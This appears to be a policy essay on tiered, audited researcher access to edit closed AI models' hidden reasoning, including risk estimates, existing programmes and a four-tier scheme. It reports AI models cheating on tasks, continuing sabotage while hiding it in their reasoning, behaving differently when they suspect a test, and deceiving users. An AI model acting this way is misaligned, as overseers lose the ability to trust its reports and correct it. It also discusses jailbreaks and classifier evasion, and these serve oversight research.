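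People choose which sessions to post, so these rates may not apply to private ones. Panfilov and colleagues expect private collections to contain more sensitive information. They could not check every recovered word against the original reasoning.

Researchers who invent their prompts avoid this risk. Resampling real users' sessions makes tests more realistic, but researchers may then see details that even the users don't know are there. Removing names from the visible conversation wouldn't be enough, because about 9 per cent of the items in real sessions (64 of 704) appeared only in the reasoning.

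### Added risk for three groups

The risk of write access depends on whether it goes to the public, to vetted users with classifiers on, or to vetted users with classifiers off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 members of the public would try to misuse it. Suppose a developer also vets 200 researchers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the access or losing control of their account. The expected number of cases among the researchers is then 0.2.

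| Group | Expected misusers (n) | Success without write access (p₀) | Success with it (p₁) | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, classifiers on | 100 | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| Vetted, classifiers on | 0.2 | 2% | 3% | 0.002 |
| Vetted, classifiers off | 0.2 | 50% | 80% | 0.06 |

If the public had write access, even a small increase in the success rate of misuse would matter because so many people could use it. Vetting couldn't reduce the number of misusers, and industrial copiers would get the same permission as everyone else. Write access would most help attackers who need abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

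In this example, the added risk of misuse is 500 times smaller for vetted users with classifiers on. The classifiers limit what a dishonest researcher could obtain, and the developer knows who the researcher is. With this group, copying and privacy may be larger concerns than dangerous answers, especially if researchers can read the reasoning or use other people's sessions.

For vetted users with classifiers off, the model's own refusals may be the last technical barrier, and write access could weaken them. But most of the danger comes from switching off the classifiers, which adds about 0.1 expected successes in the example (0.2 × 48 per cent), compared with 0.06 from write access. With a helpful-only model, write access would add much less.

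The average damage per success can change the ranking. In the table, vetted users with classifiers off add far fewer successes than the public, but if each of their successes did 20 times as much damage, the expected harm would be slightly greater (0.06 × 20 = 1.2). Such a difference is plausible in biology. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It also thinks a highly capable state might get those abilities anyway, for example by stealing the model's parameters, which would give the thieves full write access.

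No developer appears to have published the figures needed to replace the invented ones:

- how often harmful requests succeed when someone inserts text into a leading closed model's real hidden reasoning
- how much the answer depends on whether the text goes into the reasoning or the visible reply
- how often classifiers miss harmful text that follows an insertion, and how this compares with the best attack that doesn't use one
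- how much hidden reasoning people can recover when they may write but not read
- how much real reasoning improves a copied model beyond what answers and summaries already provide
- how often vetted researchers misuse special access, leak records or lose control of their accounts

Developers could estimate the first three without giving outsiders new access. They could run the same harmful requests with no inserted text, with text inserted into the answer, and with text inserted into the reasoning, each with classifiers on and off. Anthropic already uses partial-turn prefill in its own audits, so it could test at least insertion into the answer with its existing tools.

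## How tiered or audited access could work

AI developers already give some people permissions that ordinary customers lack. They check an applicant's identity, relax certain safeguards and withdraw the permission if the person breaks the rules. The same methods could control write access to hidden reasoning, although no programme that OpenAI or Anthropic has published offers it. The difficulty is keeping out people who would misuse the access without making the research too slow, too shallow or too dependent on the developer's goodwill.

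### What existing programmes unlock

In June 2026, OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access that comes close to what a researcher would need. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final model, to its raw reasoning and to what it calls a "railfree" version, a term it doesn't define. METR doesn't mention being able to edit the reasoning.

Editing the model's reasoning might have helped METR, which observed the model reasoning about the evaluation itself. METR found the model's open misconduct, such as cheating on tasks, reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection, and it thought traditional pre-release tests couldn't rule this out. An evaluator with write access could at least delete a model's remarks about the evaluation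 and see whether it behaved worse, as researchers did with OpenAI's o3.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Both sides understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's newer agreement with Anthropic does not give the company that right.

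Government institutes also get special access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which the defence think tank RUSI published with Google's support, reports that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The institute's work on GPT-5.6 Sol depended on reading the model's reasoning. The news site Forkast reports that in 76 per cent of the cases where the model actively continued sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but didn't disclose it. The invented histories that the institute gave Claude models sometimes included reasoning. They are the nearest published case of an outside body writing into a closed model's reasoning, though this is different from editing what the model has just produced.

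OpenAI and Anthropic also run larger cybersecurity programmes that are open to applications. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of its Daybreak line of security products, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments. Adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue, but individuals can't apply for Red. Approved users get fewer refusals on certain models, but on the newest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red users do. Individuals must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key.

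Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals, including independent researchers, can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Red Team Access, for organisations that attack systems with permission, allows up to 75 users, and Specialized Access, for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, allows up to 25. Organisations in the two higher tiers must attest that they carry out background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network traffic.

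Both companies relax only their cybersecurity safeguards in these programmes, so someone studying deception would gain little. Neither lists raw or editable reasoning among the benefits. Free API credits for researchers don't solve the problem either, because they pay for more runs but the server still rejects an edited thinking block.

| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What the developer records | Who controls publication |
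|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | One evaluator, by agreement | "Railfree" model and raw reasoning | Not stated | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| UK institute's tests of Claude | A government body, by agreement | Models before release, reasoning, invented histories | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Verified individuals (Blue only), organisations and governments | Fewer cybersecurity refusals; specialised models with Red | No automatic exemption from data retention | Not stated |
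| Anthropic's verification programme | Verified individuals (lowest tier only) and organisations | Fewer cybersecurity blocks | Retains data, with limited exemptions | Not stated |

### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives evaluators more than either cybersecurity programme does, but signing it is optional. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers can use the code or another method to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including by requesting access to them, was due to begin on 2 August 2026. A researcher whom a developer turns away can't use that power.

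A developer that has signed the Code must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators before releasing one of the most capable models. Exceptions include cases where the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time, computing power and engineering support to use that access properly.

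After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning "if available", and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for judging applications. It may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission, or retaliate against evaluators who meet conditions such as not intentionally disrupting the service. It also can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's agreement with METR, by contrast, gave the company a right of approval.

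The Code's provisions on evaluator access cover reading a model's reasoning but don't mention inserting, editing or resampling it, so a developer could follow them and still refuse all write access. An evaluator could argue for write access on the grounds that the Code's list of possible kinds of access is not exhaustive, and that evaluators must use methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving them. Deleting a model's remarks about being tested is such a method. A developer could reply that tests must also match the model's expected use, and that customers can't edit reasoning. But customers' ordinary requests aren't tests, so a model that doesn't suspect it's being tested may match expected use more closely than one that does.

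American and British evaluators depend more on developers' consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release and set up voluntary testing agreements with developers, according to Hurel and colleagues. They also cite a British policy paper from September 2025, which acknowledged that evaluators struggle to get the information they need but did not give them a right to it.

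The US government can also influence who gets access. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), at the government's request, OpenAI first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. A research programme for the strongest models might therefore need the government's consent as well as the developer's.

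### A four-tier scheme

The four tiers below combine elements of these programmes and published proposals for outside access. No developer offers them in this form. The numerical limits are illustrative, except for the limit of 20 business days, which comes from the EU's code.

| Tier | Permissions | Checks | Logs | Limits | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public use | Summaries of reasoning, and complete earlier messages where the API accepts them; no write access | Ordinary account checks | Ordinary customer records | Ordinary usage limits | Jailbreaks, and copying through fake accounts |
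| 2. Identified researchers | Write access without read access; the server returns measured outcomes; classifiers on | Identity, security key, short research plan | Every edit and result, with automatic checks for misuse | 500 different prompts a month; invented prompts only; access expires after 90 days | Results may reveal a little of the reasoning |
| 3. Approved projects | Read access, write access and resampling; classifiers on | Review of the project and the people | Full sessions and everything that leaves the environment | 2,000 different prompts per project, inside a system the developer hosts | People can copy text by hand, and the reasoning may contain harmful details |
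| 4. Evaluators | Raw reasoning, write access and reduced safeguards, including helpful-only models | Background checks and an assessment of the evaluator's security | Full sessions, kept away from the developer's research staff | Named people, for a fixed period of at least 20 business days | A dishonest or hacked evaluator could obtain dangerous answers |

The checks become stricter at tiers that add new risks. Researchers in tier 3 can read the hidden reasoning, which raises the risk of copying. Evaluators in tier 4 can use the model without some safeguards, so it may give them dangerous answers. Someone studying how a model does arithmetic doesn't need a helpful-only version, and can work in a lower tier that doesn't require background checks.

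The limits count different prompts, not total runs, so that they restrict copying without blocking research that resamples the same problem many times.

Hurel and colleagues mapped the risks of outside access through three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. They put raw reasoning in the same category as ordinary answers and token probabilities, and rate that category a high risk for jailbreaks and a medium risk for model theft. The ratings are expert judgements, which they describe as indicative.

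In one access scheme, the highest-risk type of access is writing to a model's internals, which means changing its parameters, internal activity or safety controls. A developer should not apply the same controls to edits of the reasoning text just because both are called "write access". Changed parameters can affect every later user, while an edit to the reasoning text affects only the conversation that contains it.

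### Submitting edits without seeing the reasoning

In tier 2, a researcher would submit an experiment and get back only the results. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model checks its arithmetic when finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The researcher sends the question, a rule for the edit and a rule for scoring. The edit rule might be to find the first line that gives a remainder of 21, change the 21 to 14 and delete everything after that line. A separate model on the developer's server finds the line, and the original model continues from there 100 times. The researcher learns that, say, 83 of the answers were 21 and 17 were something else.

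This would reveal very little hidden text. A count from 100 runs can have 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, so it carries at most

log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits of information

A thousand such counts carry about 6,700 bits, or roughly 830 bytes. That is enough for a paragraph of ordinary text, or a few paragraphs with clever compression. A reasoning text of 5,000 tokens takes up about 20,000 bytes. The limit holds even if a dishonest researcher designs the scoring rules to extract the reasoning piece by piece, as long as the server returns only the counts.

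The method could also use resampled edits, which affected models much more than handwritten edits did in experiments by Macar and colleagues. The researcher would describe the meaning they wanted, and the server would generate candidate sentences and choose one that matched.

But the researcher could miss mistakes that would be obvious to someone reading the reasoning. The separate model might edit the wrong line, or the original model might restate a deleted idea two sentences later. The server should report how often it found a suitable line and how often a deleted idea returned. This would catch the errors the researcher had anticipated. The arrangement would be much less useful for exploration, because many discoveries begin when somebody reads the reasoning and notices something odd.

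The researcher would also have to trust the developer to report the results honestly. An independent auditor could check by reading the stored runs behind a random sample of results. If 5 per cent of the results were wrong and the auditor checked 60 of them, the chance of finding at least one error would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The auditor must choose which runs to inspect, and the developer must store every run before it knows which ones the auditor will pick. Otherwise the developer could prepare a clean set of records for inspection.

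### One experiment from application to publication

Suppose a three-person university team wants to know whether a closed model deceives users more often when its reasoning doesn't mention a test. They need to read the reasoning to find mentions of a test, so they apply for tier 3. Their application names the model version and includes 40 invented scenarios, the rule for choosing where to cut the reasoning, and a definition of deception. They attach results from an open-weight model to show they can run the method. An independent reviewer keeps a dated copy of the application, so the team can prove when they had the idea if someone at the company later publishes something similar.

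The developer approves the project within ten business days and opens an environment on its own servers. For each scenario, the team finds a point where the model has written that it may be in a test. They run 100 continuations from each of three versions:

- the original remark
- a reworded remark with the same meaning
- a resampled sentence that doesn't mention a test

The reworded remark is the placebo edit. The experiment takes 12,000 runs (40 × 3 × 100) but only 40 different prompts, far below the limit.

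Suppose the model deceives the user in 4 per cent of runs with the original remark, 4.5 per cent with the reworded one and 9 per cent when the remark is gone. The act of editing seems to matter little, and removing the remark raises the rate by 4.5 percentage points compared with the placebo. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points. But runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so the team should treat the 40 scenarios as the sample. If the effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin is

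1.96 × 12 / √40 ≈ 3.7 points

The true effect could then plausibly lie between about 1 and 8 points. The team would need more scenarios to narrow that range, since extra runs of the existing ones would help much less.

The team exports the counts and its code, and asks permission to quote six short passages of reasoning. The developer has up to 30 business days to object to anything confidential, the same limit as in the EU's code. The developer objects to one passage that contains part of a hidden instruction. The team replaces the passage with a description and notes the removal in the paper. The full reasoning stays on the developer's servers, where a second approved team can check the analysis.

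The experiment itself is cheap. If each run produces 5,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $25, the 12,000 runs cost $1,500. The developer's staff time could cost more, since forty hours of review and support at $150 an hour would come to $6,000. Charnock and colleagues expect outside access to strain developers' staff. They suggest adopting common standards to reduce negotiation and assigning someone to coordinate each evaluation.

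Delay is a bigger problem. Ten business days for approval, five for setup, 20 for the experiment and 30 for the publication check add up to 65 business days, or 13 weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 only 12 weeks after Fable 5, so the paper could come out after the model's successor. A developer could reduce the delay by approving a project once for a whole family of models, so the team could repeat the experiment on each new release without applying again. The developer should also keep the old version available. Charnock and colleagues point out that other researchers need stable access to the same model to replicate a result.

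### Stolen credentials and leaked reasoning

Careful vetting doesn't help if someone steals an approved researcher's login. Hurel and colleagues warn that stolen credentials, and access that stays open after a project ends, make almost every other risk worse. They cite an August 2025 case in which attackers stole a trusted chatbot supplier's login tokens and used them to take large amounts of data from its customers' Salesforce systems.

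Short-lived credentials limit the damage a thief can do. Anthropic lets members of its lowest cybersecurity tier use only API keys that expire within seven days, and will stop accepting API keys from that tier on 15 December 2026. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, compared with six months for a key that lasts a year. Write access could also use short-lived credentials, with a physical security key for each person and an automatic end date for each project.

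Hosting the work on the developer's servers guards against a more permanent leak. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where Meta couldn't withdraw it. In a hosted environment, researchers never receive the model's parameters, and the developer can close an account as soon as it notices something wrong. People could still photograph the screen or copy a passage by hand, but copying thousands of reasoning texts that way would be slow.

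### Who may read the logs

Logs help a developer catch misuse, but a team's logged prompts and edits could also reveal an unpublished idea months before the paper comes out. The developer, which has its own safety researchers, could copy the idea or quietly fix a flaw the team found before anyone reports it. Training the next model on the team's prompts would also spoil any attempt to repeat the test.

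Current rules differ on how much developers can monitor outside researchers. Anthropic requires most members of its verification programme to accept data retention and, by default, human review of automated safety flags. The EU's code bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluation without the evaluator's permission. If a developer applied the EU rule strictly to write access, it would have trouble noticing a stolen account. Reading everything, though, would deter the critics whose work it most needs.

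As a compromise, software could check every session for misuse and show staff only the ones it flags. These reviewers should not work on research, and the system should record each time somebody opens a log, so that an auditor can ask why. In tier 4, the evaluator or an outside custodian could hold the full logs and release them to the developer if there was evidence of misuse. Similarly, Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store their data in cloud systems they control.

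These arrangements reduce the risk but don't remove it. A classifier can wrongly flag research on dangerous behaviour as misuse, so a flagged session may be the one that contains the new idea. Researchers should at least be told when a person has read their session. If the company later publishes the same finding, the researchers can then show the reviewer both their dated application and the log record.

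### Refusals, interruptions and appeals

A developer that controls access could refuse a project because it expects bad publicity, or withdraw permission halfway through. Applicants to the cybersecurity programmes have little protection against this. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, but it also decides the new application. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it.

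Access can be interrupted without any bad faith. OpenAI removed some individual users' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't guarantee approval. If an organisation in one of Anthropic's two higher tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes somebody. Either interruption could ruin an experiment that compares results collected over several weeks.

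An independent panel could hear appeals. It might have three members: a security specialist, a researcher who knows the methods and a lawyer. The developers could pay into a common fund, but a separate body should appoint the members so that no company can replace one who rules against it. The panel would need different powers for different decisions:

| Decision | Who decides first | Deadline | What the panel can do |
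|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 application | Developer | Two business days | Overrule a refusal |
| Tier 3 application | Developer | Ten business days | Overrule a refusal, or ask for a safer design |
| Tier 4 application | Developer, with government where necessary | Twenty business days | Publish an opinion |
| Emergency suspension | Developer | Immediate, with written reasons in two business days | Restore access if the reasons don't hold up |
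| Removal of text before publication | Developer | Thirty business days | Overrule a removal that doesn't protect confidential or dangerous information |

The first two deadlines are realistic because Anthropic already aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is currently delaying Red Team reviews. If a developer missed the tier 2 deadline, the applicant could automatically get access with a low limit on prompts. Automatic approval would be reckless for tier 4, where a mistake could give a stranger a model without safeguards.

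The panel should not be able to force a developer to grant tier 4 access, because its members may not see all the security information. But it could publish the number of applications, refusals and suspensions, and give the reasons in general terms. Outsiders could then see whether a company kept turning down its critics. Unless a contract or law bound the developer, it could ignore the panel or leave the scheme after an unwelcome decision. The EU's code sets a deadline for publication and requires published criteria, but its access rules don't give rejected applicants an independent appeal.

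### Small teams

Security rules cost small teams more per project than they cost large teams. Suppose managed devices, background checks and the paperwork for them cost $30,000 a year. An evaluator with 15 projects would pay $2,000 for each, while a team with one project would pay the whole amount. Some people can't qualify however much they spend. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic's two higher tiers are open only to organisations.

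A hosted environment helps because the developer provides most of the security. Universities could also share a secure room and a security officer, so a student could get access through a sponsor without needing a company. Sponsors would have to accept people from other institutions, or their favouritism would replace the developer's.

Small teams also need a way to prove themselves without a famous employer. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme offers one. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can instead show that it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers and advertises its services publicly. It also has to supply recent evidence, such as a redacted report or a client reference. For research on reasoning, a better proof would be to repeat a published editing experiment on an open-weight model and share the code, which a student could do on rented computers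 without asking anyone's permission.

The student could then start in tier 2, where a mistake would do little harm, and use a completed project to support an application for tier 3. Anonymous researchers would still be excluded from every tier above public use, because those tiers depend on knowing who is responsible. They could continue to work on open-weight models, and an identified researcher could repeat their most important experiments on closed models.
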